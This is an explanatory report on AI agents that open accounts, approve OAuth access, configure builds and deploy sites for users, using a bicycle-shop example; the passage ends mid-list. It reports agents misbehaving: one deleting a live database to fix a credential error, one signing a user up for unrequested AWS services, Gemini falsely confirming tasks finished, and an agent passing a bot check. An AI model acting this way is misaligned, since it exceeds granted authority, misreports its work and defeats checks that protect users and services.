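# AI agents that sign up for web services and deploy software for their users, and how those services can oversee them

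## How an AI agent comes to act as the user

A computer-use agent is an AI system that operates a web browser or desktop much as a person does, by reading the screen or page and then clicking, typing or running a script. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta offer agents to the public, and people use them to fill in forms, book appointments and shop. An agent can also open an account with a company its user has never dealt with, approve one application's access to another, configure a build (the automated process that turns source code into a running site) and put the result online. In this report, the "agent provider" is the company that runs the agent, and the "service" is the third-party website or platform the agent uses.

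Services designed their sign-up forms, login pages and permission dialogs for people. When an agent uses them, the service receives the same form fields and clicks as it would from a person, so its staff have to work out who acted, on whose authority and within what limits.

For example, the owner of a small bicycle repair shop might ask an agent to set up a website where customers can book repairs. The site's source code is already stored in an online repository at a company where the owner has an account (the code host). The agent still needs an account with a company whose servers will run the site (the hosting company), a database to store the bookings, and a domain (the web address customers will type). It also has to link the hosting account to the repository so that the hosting company can fetch the code. Of the four services involved, only the code host has dealt with the owner before.

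### The computer-use loop

The model receives a task and a picture of the screen and chooses an action, a program carries it out, and the model receives a new picture and chooses again. OpenAI's developer documentation describes one round of this process. The developer's application sends the task, and the model returns an ordered list of actions, such as a left click at the point 405 pixels across and 157 down, followed by typing "penguin". The application translates these into real mouse and keyboard input and returns a screenshot of the updated screen. The exchange repeats until the model stops requesting actions. The model has only a few actions to choose from: click, double-click, drag, move, scroll, press a key, type, wait and take a screenshot.

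The model acts on a website only through a separate program. It outputs a description of an action, and the program either executes the action or blocks it. The agent's provider can use this program to restrict the agent to a list of approved sites, or to stop and ask the user before a purchase. The web service cannot see or control the program.

OpenAI now recommends a newer variant for its GPT-6 Astra model, in which the model writes a script instead of a list of clicks. The script uses a library such as Playwright, which controls a browser, or PyAutoGUI, which controls a desktop's mouse and keyboard. One script can combine many actions with loops and conditions, and it can read the page's underlying structure directly, without a screenshot. An agent could therefore fill in a whole sign-up form in one step and look at the screen only afterwards. OpenAI advises taking a new screenshot after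 each short group of actions, but developers can choose otherwise, so a service cannot assume that an agent checks the screen between clicks.

The state of the browser is separate from the conversation with the model. OpenAI warns developers that resuming the conversation does not restore a login; the application must keep the browser session alive to preserve it. The agent's ability to act as someone therefore depends on the browser session.

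### Sessions and cookies

A web server treats each request as new unless something links it to earlier ones. For logins, that link is usually a cookie. When a person signs in with a password, and perhaps a code from a phone, the server records the login and sends the browser a cookie containing a long random string. The browser includes the cookie in every later request, and the server looks up the string and treats the request as the account holder's. This logged-in state is called a session. It lasts until the cookie expires, the user signs out or the service cancels it.

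The service checks the password once and the cookie every time after that. Notebookcheck, a technology site, points out in an article on ChatGPT's remote browser that such a cookie gives access to the account without the password or the second factor. An agent can therefore use an account without knowing the password, as long as it has a browser in which somebody has already signed in.

### The OAuth authorization code flow

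A different mechanism applies when one company's software needs access to an account at another. OAuth is the standard by which a user lets an application use an account elsewhere without handing over a password. In the example, the hosting company needs to read the shop owner's repository at the code host. OAuth's term for the company asking is the client. The usual sequence, the authorization code flow, goes like this:

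1. Ahead of time, the hosting company registers with the code host. It receives a client identifier and names a redirect address, the page to which browsers should return.
2. Someone presses "connect repository" on the hosting company's site. The site sends the browser to the code host, with the client identifier, the redirect address and the scope it wants. A scope is a named set of actions, such as reading one repository.
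3. The code host looks for a session cookie. If it finds none, it asks for a login.
4. The code host shows a consent screen, which names the hosting company and the scope and offers a button to approve and a button to refuse.
5. On approval, the code host sends the browser back to the redirect address with a short-lived code that works once.
6. The hosting company's server passes the code directly to the code host, with proof that it is the client that began the exchange, and receives an access token. This is a credential, usually short-lived, that a program presents in place of a password.
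7. The hosting company calls the code host's programming interface with the token, and the code host checks each call against the scope.

The consent screen is designed for a human at the keyboard. So is the login, but a browser with a live session skips it. Elsewhere in the flow, software compares the redirect address with the registered one, rejects a code that has already been used, and tests the client's proof so that someone who intercepts the code can't use it. No equivalent test covers the approval. The flow shows the code host that the approval came from a browser with the owner's session, but not whether the owner read the page or an agent clicked through it.

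*Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a paper for the OpenID Foundation, which sets standards for online identity, describes button presses and form submissions in ordinary software as a clear, auditable grant of intent. Agents work from looser material, such as a forwarded email thread or a scanned invoice with a spoken instruction, and have to infer how much authority the user meant to give. When an agent responds to the code host's consent screen, the host receives what looks like explicit consent but may be only the agent's reading of "put my booking site online".

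The name on the consent screen shows which client is requesting access. When a person connects a mailbox to an agent, the client is typically the agent provider, and the person decides what the agent may reach. When the shop owner's agent links the repository, the client is the hosting company, and the agent, rather than the owner, may approve the request.

### Where the agent works, and what the service sees

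Some agents work inside the user's own browser. OpenAI's *Using your computer and browser* describes a plugin that lets ChatGPT operate a person's regular Chrome, including sites where the person is already signed in. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome* offers the same for its model Claude, and advertises it as a way to use admin consoles and older portals that have no programming interface. The service receives the user's cookie from the user's computer and network address, and the browser is probably one the user has used with the service before. No new login takes place, so the service's login checks don't run.

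Both companies also let users keep the agent away from existing logins. OpenAI's Atlas browser has a logged-out mode in which the agent uses none of the user's existing cookies and logs in to accounts only with specific approval. Anthropic now gives new users of the feature a separate built-in browser by default, but those who already used Claude in Chrome keep Chrome as their default.

Other agents work in a browser that the provider hosts. OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* describes a browser that runs on a remote computer with its own cookies and sessions. It takes nothing from the browser on the user's device, so the user has to sign in again. ChatGPT pauses at the login page, an additional model checks the request for signs of phishing, and the user types the password into a secure form that passes it to the remote browser without showing it to the main model. Later tasks can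 use the same session until it expires, and the agent can keep working while the user's computer is off.

At sign-in, the service receives a correct password and, if the account requires one, a correct second factor, from a machine the account holder has never used. The account may then be active while its holder is asleep. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Work's Cloud browser allowlisting*, OpenAI's requests also carry a cryptographic signature that identifies ChatGPT as their origin, which a website can use to admit or block them. The shop owner's agent works in this kind of browser. The owner signed it in to the code host for an earlier job, and the session is still active.

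An agent can also skip the web pages and call the service's programming interface with an access token. Many do so through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a widely adopted standard for connecting models to outside tools. The service issued the token to a known client, for a known user, with a known scope, so it can refuse any call outside that scope. South treats such an agent as one more client application, and finds that existing OAuth works well when one organization controls both the agent and its tools and the user is present. OAuth may fall short when an agent works unattended across several organizations, as in the booking site example.

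According to South, browser agents bypass the controls that services have built into their APIs. Suppose the hosting company's token only permits it to read one repository. The code host's API will reject any request from the company to delete that repository. But an agent using the owner's browser session can click the same delete button as the owner, and only a further check on the website would stop it.

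An agent can use more than one of these routes in a single task. OpenAI says that ChatGPT may use a connected app, the cloud browser or both, and advises users to prefer the app when the app supports the task. A service whose API covers only part of what its website does should therefore expect agents to use the website for the rest.

### Impersonation and delegation

An agent impersonates a user when it acts with the user's own session or credentials. The service identifies only the user and records the agent's actions as the user's.

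In delegation, the agent uses a credential that names both the user and the agent and limits what the agent may do. The service can then permit, refuse and record the agent's actions separately from the user's.

An agent in a signed-in browser is impersonating the user, wherever the browser runs. A signature on the traffic identifies the agent's provider, but the session still lets the agent do everything the user may do. An ordinary OAuth token is closer to delegation because it has a scope and belongs to a named client, but it need not show whether a person or an agent prompted a particular call. Tokens that name both the user and the agent came later. South argues that delegation should replace impersonation because nobody is clearly accountable when services cannot distinguish agents from users. But delegation requires each service to build support for it. Impersonation already works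 on many websites, including those whose owners have never thought about agents, which probably explains much of its appeal to providers.

### Dots and Muse

Consumer products have now brought these arrangements to many people. On September 29, 2026, OpenAI launched Dots, which its *Introducing dots* describes as always-on agents. Each dot has its own computer and works across the apps its user connects, and the user sets what it may do on its own (OpenAI, *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots*, 2026). *Dots opens up* (Ortiz, 2026) reports that only Pro subscribers had access at first. On December 2, OpenAI extended Dots to the cheaper Plus plan and let the agents sign in to websites with saved passwords. The bicycle shop's request is an ordinary one, since OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* lists helping to build a website among everyday tasks.

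A ChatGPT dot can sign in to websites using a login from ChatGPT's own password manager, 1Password or the password manager on the user's phone, according to Xcelcor's *ChatGPT dots can now sign in to websites for you* (2026), a security site's guide to OpenAI's help pages. The user approves a login once, and the dot stays signed in until the session expires. OpenAI designed dots to ask before making a payment or booking, and leaves the most sensitive actions, such as changing a password or transferring money, to the user. OpenAI both sets and enforces these rules. Purchases can go through a separate wallet, which OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) describes as requiring a security check for each purchase and hiding the card details from the agent.

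1Password has built similar login approval for Claude and for Muse, Meta's agent, and says it saves the details of any new account in the user's vault. This suggests the company expects agents to open accounts as well as use existing ones.

Meta's *Introducing Muse* (September 8, 2026) announced Muse, a personal agent that proactively helps people with their goals. Users connect it to their email and calendars and buy things through it, using a connector from the financial technology company Plaid for payments. More than 10 million people in the United States and Canada set up accounts in the first month and a half, according to CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026).

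Fewer people use Muse regularly than have set it up. The Information's *Meta’s Muse Tops 3 Million Weekly Users* cites internal data from a few weeks after the launch showing that just over 3 million people gave Muse at least one prompt a week, and over 4 million used it in any way. *ШІ Muse вже має понад 10 мільйонів користувачів* (Сизов, 2026) reports that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said later in October that about a quarter of the people who had set up a Muse used it daily. With 10 million accounts, that would be about 2.5 million people a day.

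All of these figures come from Meta, and they count accounts and use of Muse, not logins or sign-ups at other companies' services. No user count for Dots appears to be public. The 1.2 billion weekly users in OpenAI's wallet announcement are users of ChatGPT as a whole. A service cannot work out its own agent traffic from numbers like these, but if it has many consumers in North America, some of its account holders very likely already use such an agent.

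## How an agent completes a sign-up in the browser

The shop owner has no account with the hosting company, so the agent has to open one. Some services now let agents register without a form, but this hosting company has only its ordinary sign-up page. The agent works through that page in the cloud browser, where the owner has so far signed in only to the code host.

Most steps on a sign-up page collect something the company needs and also test the person supplying it. Companies design these tests on the assumption that whoever fills in the form is the customer.

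### Email or "Continue with Google"

The agent first has to choose how the owner will log in to the new account. If it picks an email address and a password, it creates a new credential, and no outside company vouches for the owner's identity. If it picks "Continue with Google", the browser goes to Google, which checks for an existing session. Google then sends the hosting company an identity assertion, a signed statement in which one party confirms a user's identity to a service.

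An agent that signs up with the Google button gets its authority from the Google session in its browser. When a person presses the button, the hosting company can infer that Google has authenticated the account holder and that the holder wants an account, but it can't infer the second if an agent presses it. The same is true when an agent clicks on an OAuth consent screen.

An agent working in a user's regular Chrome browser can use the user's Google session if the user is signed in. Anthropic says that in the built-in browser of Claude Cowork, its desktop agent, Claude doesn't see a user's logins unless the user imports them. MacStories' *Anthropic Introduces an In-App Browser for Claude Cowork* reports that the import works on the Mac from Chrome, Edge and Firefox, but not Safari.

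To use one-click sign-up with Google, the owner would first have to sign in to Google by hand in the cloud browser. That session usually also gives access to the owner's mail and files, so the agent could get much more access than it needs for the job. An email address and password are probably the better choice for the bicycle shop.

OpenAI's ChatGPT help index lists a similar button, "Sign in with ChatGPT", which lets people use their ChatGPT identity at outside applications. At a service that accepts it, OpenAI could both run the agent and confirm the user's identity.

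### The form and the confirmation email

The agent fills in the form with what the owner has told it, such as a name, the shop's address and a phone number. The hosting company may never verify these answers and relies on people knowing their own details. But an agent can make up a plausible answer to a question its user never discussed with it.

To address this risk, OpenAI's integration recipes for developers forbid an agent to guess or invent sensitive data, including contact information. They also count typing such data into a form as sending it, so the agent must ask before typing it unless the user has already approved that specific use. Asking before typing is sensible because scripts on a web page can read a field before anyone submits the form.

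OpenAI is less strict about age checks. An agent may pass one without asking again if the user's original request explicitly allowed it. The service then receives an age declaration from software acting on a sentence in a chat.

Next, the hosting company emails a link or a code to confirm that the address works and that whoever filled in the form can read its mail. If the owner has connected a mailbox to the agent, the agent can find the email and open the link itself. The company can still send invoices and password resets to that address, but the owner may never have seen the confirmation email, so a confirmed address is no longer good evidence that its holder knows about the account. If the agent can't read the mailbox, it has to ask the owner for help, and the check works much as it did before.

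### CAPTCHAs and second factors

A CAPTCHA is a puzzle or checkbox meant to separate people from programs. Services use it on sign-up pages largely to stop one operator from opening thousands of accounts. Passing it gives the agent no authority and reveals nothing about the applicant's identity.

If the agent hands over the browser and the owner solves the puzzle, the hosting company is right to conclude that a person was present, though only for a few seconds of a sign-up that software otherwise completed. That conclusion is wrong if the agent solves the puzzle itself, and The Independent reported in 2025 that ChatGPT's agent had passed an "I'm not a robot" checkbox. Even a perfect CAPTCHA would be a poor fit for the bicycle shop, because the owner is a genuine customer who wants one account and has sent software to open it.

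A second factor, such as a code from a phone, is meant to show that the person signing in has a particular device. It works better than the CAPTCHA when the provider has the user enter the code, because the code still shows that the user had the phone at that moment. In the cloud browser, the user types the code into a secure form. In the separate ChatGPT agent feature, the user takes over the browser at login, and OpenAI says the system captures no screenshots while the user is in control.

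A second factor gives weaker protection if the agent can read the mailbox where the service sends the codes. It is also weaker if the agent enrols the second factor during sign-up and keeps the secret key that generates the codes. The shop owner should enrol it personally, on a device the agent can't reach.

### Terms and payment

The "I agree" box is meant to record that a person able to make a contract accepted a particular version of the terms. When an agent ticks it, the hosting company has a record of the click, but whether the click binds the owner is a legal question. The cloud browser's confirmation requests appear in the chat, so the owner may approve ChatGPT's description of the agreement without opening the agreement.

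The card issuer can run its own checks on a payment. If the issuer sends an approval request to the owner's phone, the request reaches the owner even if an agent filled in the card form. A card number alone shows only that the agent had access to it. Some services ask for a card even on a free plan because this makes throwaway accounts more expensive.

Companies are still working out how much of a purchase an agent should complete. 9to5Google (2026) reported in January that auto browse, which lets Google's Gemini operate Chrome, requires the user to press the buy button. But Google's *The new era of browsing* says auto browse either asks for confirmation or has the user complete the purchase.

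In June, Fortune (2026) covered a collaboration between Visa and OpenAI. Visa executive Jack Forestell described a customer who asks ChatGPT to find and buy wireless headphones for under $150. He said that moving from recommendations to purchases "requires a whole different level of trust".

A free trial that later becomes a paid plan is a harder case because the owner pays nothing at sign-up, so an agent might not treat it as a purchase. OpenAI's rule about typing financial information would still require approval to enter the card number, but the owner could approve that without understanding that charges start in thirty days.

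### The API key

The booking site may need a key to the hosting company's API, for instance so that other software can update the site. The agent opens the account settings, clicks "create key" and copies the key. It can do this because it is still logged in from signing up. Many services treat a logged-in session as enough evidence that the account holder wants to give a program access, but here the program requesting the key may also be the one that will use it.

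An API key can keep working after the browser session ends, which makes it a form of standing access, meaning authority that outlasts the task. OpenAI's recipes require the agent to ask immediately before changing persistent access such as API keys, even if the user has approved the wider task.

Creating an API key can also expose it to the model. Providers have taken care to keep passwords away from the model, but a new key normally appears on the page in plain text. If the agent takes a screenshot of that page, it sends the key to the model. OpenAI lists API keys as sensitive data, alongside passwords and one-time codes. The owner could prevent this by taking over for this step and storing the key without showing it to the agent.

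### Where current products stop and ask

Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* sets stricter rules than those of the other products compared here. It prohibits Claude from creating accounts, making purchases or bypassing bot checks, regardless of the user's permission settings. Claude needs the user's explicit permission to grant an authorisation or enter potentially sensitive information.

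According to Google's *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse*, Gemini may ask the user to take over when it reaches account creation, terms of service or the final payment. It also aims to ask for confirmation before submitting a web form.

Developers build other agents on a provider's model. Google's *Computer use* documentation describes built-in policies for these agents, including policies against autonomously registering accounts and autonomously accepting legal terms. It also offers a sample instruction that developers can adapt.

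| Product or guidance | Logging in | Creating an account | CAPTCHA | Accepting terms | Paying |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude in Chrome, from Anthropic | Uses accounts already signed in | Prohibited | May not bypass bot checks | No separate rule | Prohibited |
| Gemini in Chrome, from Google | Uses Google Password Manager with permission | May hand over to the user | No separate rule | May hand over to the user | May hand over to the user |
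| ChatGPT cloud browser, from OpenAI | User signs in | Asks before an account commitment | May need the user to take over | Asks before a legal commitment | Asks first |
| Developer recipes from OpenAI | Proceeds if the request allowed it | No separate rule; asks before submitting anything to a third party | Asks first | No separate rule; asks before representing the user | Asks first |
| Gemini developer tool, from Google | Sample instruction: ask first | Built-in restriction | Sample instruction: never solve; ask the user | Built-in restriction | Blocks or asks |

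How much the shop owner has to do would therefore vary a good deal between agents. With Claude in Chrome, the owner would have to create the hosting account before Claude could work in it. Gemini might do the research and then hand the browser to the owner at the sign-up form. ChatGPT could fill in most of the form and ask for approval before making any commitment on the owner's behalf.

OpenAI's rules have been fairly stable. *Computer use*, an earlier edition of its developer guide written around GPT-5.4, has the same list of actions that need a handover, a fresh confirmation or only prior approval. Both editions allow an agent to solve a CAPTCHA if the user agrees at the time. Google's sample instruction prohibits the model from trying, "even if you are capable". A service that relies on CAPTCHAs will therefore see different behaviour from agents that each follow their own provider's guidance.

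These rules are also less firm than they look in a table. Google writes that Gemini "may" hand control to the user and "aims" to ask first, and it warns that Gemini can mistakenly complete a purchase without permission. Anthropic offers a mode called "Skip all approvals", in which nothing automatically checks Claude's actions. Anthropic's prohibitions still apply in that mode, but they presumably depend on Claude's training or instructions.

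Developers who build their own agents must implement the confirmation step themselves. Google's safety system can label a proposed click "require_confirmation", but the developer's program must then ask the user. The sample Python function in Google's documentation is a placeholder that prints the question and immediately returns "CONTINUE", so an agent that used it unchanged would proceed without the user's approval. Google also lets developers switch off some of its safety policies.

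Scripts make enforcement even harder, because a single approval of "run this script?" may cover filling in the form, accepting the terms and clicking the final button. OpenAI's recipes tell developers to enforce permissions inside the tools the script uses. They allow one confirmation to cover several well-defined actions that are about to happen, but not unclear future steps.

The hosting company can't tell from the submitted form whether the owner read every line, typed "yes" in a chat or never heard from the agent.

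### How often agents finish the job

In January 2025, OpenAI published results for its Computer-Using Agent, an early computer-use model. It completed 38.1% of tasks on OSWorld, which tests the use of a whole desktop computer, compared with 72.4% for people. On WebArena, which uses working imitations of sites such as shops and forums, it completed 58.1%, compared with 78.2% for people. It completed 87.0% of tasks on WebVoyager, which uses live public websites.

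These figures are nearly two years old and come from models several generations behind current ones, so they are a poor guide to what an agent can do now. They also cover many kinds of task, and none of the three scores is a success rate for sign-ups. A model could do very well at finding products on a shopping site and still struggle to retrieve a confirmation email from another tab. The human scores show that people also fail at some multi-step computer tasks.

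Long tasks are difficult partly because errors compound. Suppose the hosting sign-up has twelve steps: find the right page, choose a login method, fill in the form, pick a plan, deal with the CAPTCHA, accept the terms, submit, find the email, open the link, enter the card, enrol a second factor and create the key. If each step succeeds 98% of the time and the errors are independent, the chance that all twelve succeed is

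0.98¹² ≈ 0.78, or 78%.

More than one sign-up in five would include an error. The share completed without one falls to 54% if the agent succeeds at 95% of steps, and rises to 89% if it succeeds at 99%. To raise that share to 95%, the agent would need to succeed at about 99.6% of steps.

The booking site needs three new accounts, for hosting, the database and the domain. If each sign-up takes twelve steps and the agent gets each step right 98% of the time, it has about a 48% chance of opening all three accounts without a mistake.

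Agents can notice and correct some of their mistakes. If an agent fixes half of its errors, its success rate per step rises from 98% to 99%, and its success rate for one sign-up rises from 78% to 89%. Taking a screenshot after each short group of actions is therefore worth the time. A postcode typed in the wrong field is easy to correct before the agent submits the form, and much harder afterwards.

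Errors aren't really independent, either. Suppose an agent never fails on the forms of half of all services and succeeds at 96% of steps on the rest. Its average per step is still 98%, but it completes every sign-up in the first group and only 61% in the second, or about 81% overall. A service therefore can't assume that a general benchmark score applies to its own page. Its staff would learn more by running agents through a test copy of the form and counting how many accounts are set up correctly.

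### What a failed sign-up looks like

Duplicate accounts are worth checking for. If the next page loads slowly after an agent submits the form, the agent may try again with a different username or login method. OpenAI warned in an earlier version of its cloud browser help page that the final screenshot could appear blank even when a task had finished, and told users to review the result before retrying. Without that check, the shop owner could end up with two hosting accounts, each with its own trial and perhaps its own bill. The owner could also create a second account weeks later by returning through "Continue with Google", if the agent signed up with an email address and the service doesn't link the two.

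A mistaken choice of plan is harder to detect because the sign-up looks normal. The agent might leave a preselected annual plan in place, or choose a tier with features a small booking site will never use. The hosting company may not find out until the owner disputes the charge.

A wrong email address can do more damage. If the agent mistypes the address, the confirmation message goes to a stranger or to nobody. If it uses the owner's personal address instead of the shop's, the message arrives and every check passes, but invoices and security warnings go to a mailbox the shop's staff may not read. OpenAI's *Operator System Card*, written for an early browser agent, identified mistakes that are hard to reverse as a risk. An account attached to an address nobody controls is an example, since password recovery usually depends on that address.

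An agent can also report success when the sign-up is incomplete. Google says Gemini may confirm that a task is done when it isn't. For example, an agent might submit the form but never open the confirmation link, leaving an account that can't host anything. The hosting company would see an unverified account with no further activity, while the owner would believe the site was nearly ready.

A status message in the agent's software can also be misleading. In OpenAI's interface, "completed" on a requested action means the model has finished writing the request, but the developer's program may not have carried it out yet. OpenAI therefore tells developers to check the outcome instead of relying on the model's final answer. For the hosting account, someone would need to sign in, check that the email address is correct and confirmed, and look at the plan and the next billing date.

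## How an agent configures a build and puts it online

Once the hosting, database and domain accounts are open, the agent has to connect them, mostly by giving one service access to another. Most of these connections leave that access in place after setup is finished.

The steps below follow the usual order, although an agent often returns to earlier ones. For example, it can't finish the site's login page until it knows the site's final address.

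### Connecting the repository

To link the repository, the agent approves the hosting company's request on the code host's consent screen. Real requests often cover more than reading one repository. Vercel, a hosting company, publishes the permissions that its app requests on GitHub, a widely used code host. The app can read and write source code, create repositories and manage webhooks, which are addresses where a service automatically sends an account's events. Vercel gives a reason for each permission, such as writing source code to set up new projects from templates. The bicycle shop's code already exists, but the owner would still have to grant that permission along with the rest.

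Vercel's *New GitHub App permissions for Actions and Workflows* announced two additional permissions that let Vercel's own agent read the logs of automated workflows and edit the files that define them. A workflow file contains commands for GitHub to run, often with access to the repository's secrets, so permission to edit it is close to permission to run code on GitHub.

The owner can give the app access to all repositories or only selected ones. If a repository doesn't appear in Vercel's list, Vercel's help page suggests adding that repository or selecting all of them. Either works, but an agent that selects all of them gives Vercel far more access than the booking site needs. When an organization owns the code, GitHub asks the organization's owners to approve requests from anyone else. The shop owner has a personal account, so nobody else will review the request.

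GitHub issues two kinds of token to an app like this. According to GitHub, a user access token can do only what both the user and the app are allowed to do, while an installation access token depends on the app's permissions alone. If an employee can only read the repository, the employee's user token can't change the code, but the app's installation token still can. The user token is therefore safer for an agent working for one person, and Mistral's *GitHub repositories and permissions* says that the French AI company's coding agent uses it to read and write code.

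### Build settings, secrets and the database

The agent now fills in the build settings. These usually include one command to install the packages the site depends on and another to turn the source code into a running site. The hosting company runs whatever commands the settings contain. A successful build doesn't show that the commands were harmless, because packages can run their own scripts during installation.

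The same page lists environment variables, which are named settings that the site's code reads when it runs and often during the build. Developers use them to keep passwords out of the repository. But any code that runs in the build, including code from strangers, can read the variables available to the build. Vercel therefore asks the owner or a team member to authorize a build when somebody proposes a change from their own copy of the repository. It does not ask for this authorization when the agent pushes a change directly to the owner's repository.

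An agent can also publish a secret by accident. In Next.js, a popular framework for building websites, any variable whose name begins with NEXT_PUBLIC_ can end up in the code that visitors' browsers download. If the booking page fails because it can't read the database password, adding this prefix to the variable's name might fix the error, but every visitor could then find the password.

To create the database, the agent picks a plan and a region and copies a connection string, a line of text with the database's address, a username and a password. The first username a database company supplies often has full control, including permission to delete every table, but the booking site only needs to add, read and change bookings. The agent could create a second username limited to those actions, but it may never do so if it stops once the site works, because the site works just as well with the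 first one.

### Registering an OAuth client

The shop's staff need a private page to see the bookings. The agent lets them sign in with their code host accounts so that the site doesn't have to store passwords. In this OAuth exchange, the booking site is the client. The agent registers it at the code host with a name and a redirect address, and sets it to request a scope that covers only each person's name and email address. The code host returns a client identifier and a secret, which the agent stores as environment variables.

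A typing error in the redirect address breaks the login, and an unnecessary redirect address, such as one for an abandoned test site, allows login codes to be sent to another place.

*Computer Use Kills the Config Tax, Not the Trust Tax* (Phoenix, 2026) is one developer's anecdote about using an agent for this job. Phoenix needed to register a product with six platforms (X, TikTok, Instagram, Facebook, YouTube and LinkedIn) and began with Google's developer console, the only setup the article describes in detail. Phoenix signed in by hand, and Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, then worked in that browser session. It read the redirect address and scopes from the product's source code. It found that the login client already existed but the YouTube client didn't, so it created only the YouTube client and saved its secret in 1Password.

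Phoenix left consent screens, second-factor checks, password prompts and billing to a human. When Google rejected an email address for a test user, the agent reported the error, kept the valid address and asked what to do.

Phoenix argues that the rest is safe to leave unwatched because the agent only copies known values into forms. The work is probably tedious, but Phoenix probably understates the risk. Anyone who can edit the repository can change the values the agent copies, including the redirect address. The job also creates a new secret, which the agent handles before storing it.

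Google's rules limited the damage a mistake could do. Phoenix left the new OAuth client in testing mode, where sensitive YouTube permissions work only for named test users. Google's reviewers must approve the client before the public can use it. A service that registers OAuth clients can apply similar rules without knowing whether a person or an agent filled in the form.

### Webhooks, the domain and the first deployment

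After the repository is connected, the hosting company receives a webhook for each push, a new set of changes sent to the repository. Vercel deploys every push by default. Pushes to the main branch go live on the site's own domain, so anyone who can write to that branch can change what the shop's customers see. Vercel also makes it quick to return to an earlier version.

The agent may add a deploy hook, a web address that starts a new deployment when a program sends a request to it. The shop might use one to rebuild the site each night with updated opening hours. Vercel warns that anyone with the address can deploy the project, and Cloudflare, another hosting company, says its hooks need no separate authorization. A stranger with the address can only rebuild what is already in the repository, but repeated builds could cost the owner money. Vercel also lets users create and delete deploy hooks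 from the command line, so an agent doesn't need the settings page to make one.

The agent registers a domain name and adds DNS records that direct its traffic to the hosting company. These records can also control where the shop's email goes, so someone with access to the domain account could redirect the mail and then request password resets for other accounts that use the shop's email address. If the owner later closes the hosting account but leaves the DNS record in place, another customer of the hosting company may be able to claim the shop's web address there.

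Finally, the agent deploys the site and tests it. It can make a booking, look for the new row in the database and sign in to the staff page. It should also try things that ought to fail, such as opening the staff page while signed out, because a site could pass the other tests and still show every customer's phone number to the public.

### What remains afterwards

The table lists what the booking site could leave behind. Its time limits for GitHub come from GitHub's *Token expiration and revocation*. Other services set their own limits.

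| Credential or access | Who holds it | What it permits | When it expires | How the owner removes it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passwords for the three new accounts | Owner, in a password manager | Full control of each account | Usually only when the owner changes them | Change the password or close the account |
| Browser sessions at all four services | The agent's cloud browser | Nearly everything the owner can do on each website | Each service sets a limit | Sign out, or cancel the session at the service |
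| Hosting company's app at the code host | Hosting company | Reading the repository, and often writing to it | No fixed date | Uninstall the app at the code host |
| User access token for that app | Hosting company | Only what both the owner and the app may do | On GitHub, after eight hours by default, but the app can renew it | Revoke the app's authorization |
| Webhook and its signing secret | Code host and hosting company | Reporting each push, which starts a deployment | Usually no fixed date | Disconnect the repository |
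| Deploy hook | Anyone who has the address | Starting a deployment | Usually no fixed date | Delete the hook |
| API key for the hosting account | Owner, and any program with a copy | Updating the site, or more if the key is broad | Depends on the hosting company | Delete the key |
| Database password | Hosting company, as an environment variable | Reading and changing bookings, perhaps deleting them all | Usually when someone changes it | Change it, then update the site |
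| OAuth client secret | Hosting company, as an environment variable | Identifying the booking site to the code host | Depends on the code host | Replace the secret or delete the client |
| Staff login tokens | Booking site | Reading each person's name and email address | On GitHub, after a year without use | Each person revokes the site's access |
| Domain registration and DNS records | Domain company, in the owner's name | Directing the shop's web and email traffic | At the end of the paid term, unless it renews | Delete the records and turn off renewal |
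| Stored payment card | Hosting, database and domain companies | Charging for plans and renewals | When the card expires, or later if the bank updates it | Cancel the plans and remove the card |

The owner asked for one website and now has to keep track of twelve kinds of access at four companies. No single company can see the whole list. The agent has most of this information while it is working, so the owner should ask it for a written inventory before the task ends, leaving out the secrets themselves.

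An incident in April 2026 shows why leftover credentials matter. Cybersecurity News' *AI Coding Agent Powered by Claude Opus 4.6 Deletes Production Database* (2026) reports that an agent in the coding tool Cursor was doing routine work on a test system for PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses. The agent ran into a credential problem and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume, which turned out to hold the company's live data. The disruption lasted about 30 hours.

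The hosting company was Railway, whose account of the incident is Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. The agent had found a long-lived Railway token in a file on the user's machine. Railway offers tokens limited to one project, but this one covered the customer's entire account. Abdelwahab admits that Railway's design made the broad token the easiest to create. Users had 48 hours to undo a deletion made in Railway's dashboard, but the API deleted the volume at once. Railway recovered the data and has since added the 48-hour delay to the API.

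The model was older, but a newer one that found the same token would have had the same access. Solo.io, a software company, writes in *Introducing agentdesktop* that AI tools leave long-lived keys and tokens scattered across configuration files, where they are hard to inventory and revoke. Solo.io has an interest in this claim because it was announcing a tool to address the problem, but the Railway case supports it.

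### When an agent acquires more than the task needs

An agent can also sign its user up for services unrelated to the task. *An AI Agent Signed Him Up for AWS Services* (Smith, 2026) describes how Christian Posta, a senior technologist at Solo.io, asked an agent to fix a fault on his machine. The agent fixed it, but also signed him up for services he had never requested at AWS, Amazon's cloud business. He wasn't sure what else it had touched.

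This anecdote is told second-hand in an article about the product Posta's employer had just released, so it doesn't show how often this happens. But an agent that impersonates an existing customer can easily order extra services. AWS is also making requests from agents more ordinary. Its *Connect an AI coding tool* describes a limited release that lets customers' coding tools create and manage cloud resources for them.

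Some services limit the damage with spending caps or temporary accounts. A spending cap wouldn't stop an agent from signing up for something free, and the price is a poor indication of what the new service or credential can do.

### A valid purchase and safe authority

*Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, September 2026) analyses this problem, which it calls the "post-fulfillment activation gap". A service can check that the agent had permission to order something, that the price was within budget and that the order arrived, but none of those checks shows whether the agent should be allowed to use what arrived.

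They give three cases. In the first, an agent is allowed to spend $20 on one isolated, read-only machine. The payment, order and receipt are all correct, but the machine comes with administrator rights and can reach outside networks. In the second, the agent is allowed one active worker (a program that runs tasks for it) but signs up for four free ones under different aliases. Budget checks don't catch this because the agent spends nothing. In the third, the agent returns a purchase and gets a refund, but the credential that came with it still works. If the agent then buys a replacement, it has two working credentials when the policy allows only one.

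In the first case, suppose two orders produce identical records, but one delivers a read-only credential and the other an administrator's. A check that uses only the record must treat both orders the same way, so it will either approve the dangerous credential or refuse the safe one. To decide correctly, it needs evidence of what the provider delivered, or a reliable upper limit on what the provider could deliver.

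Zhu and Wang propose to put a program called a broker between the agent and the provider. For the booking site's database, their six steps would go like this:

1. **Propose.** The agent asks for one database, and the broker checks that the task allows it.
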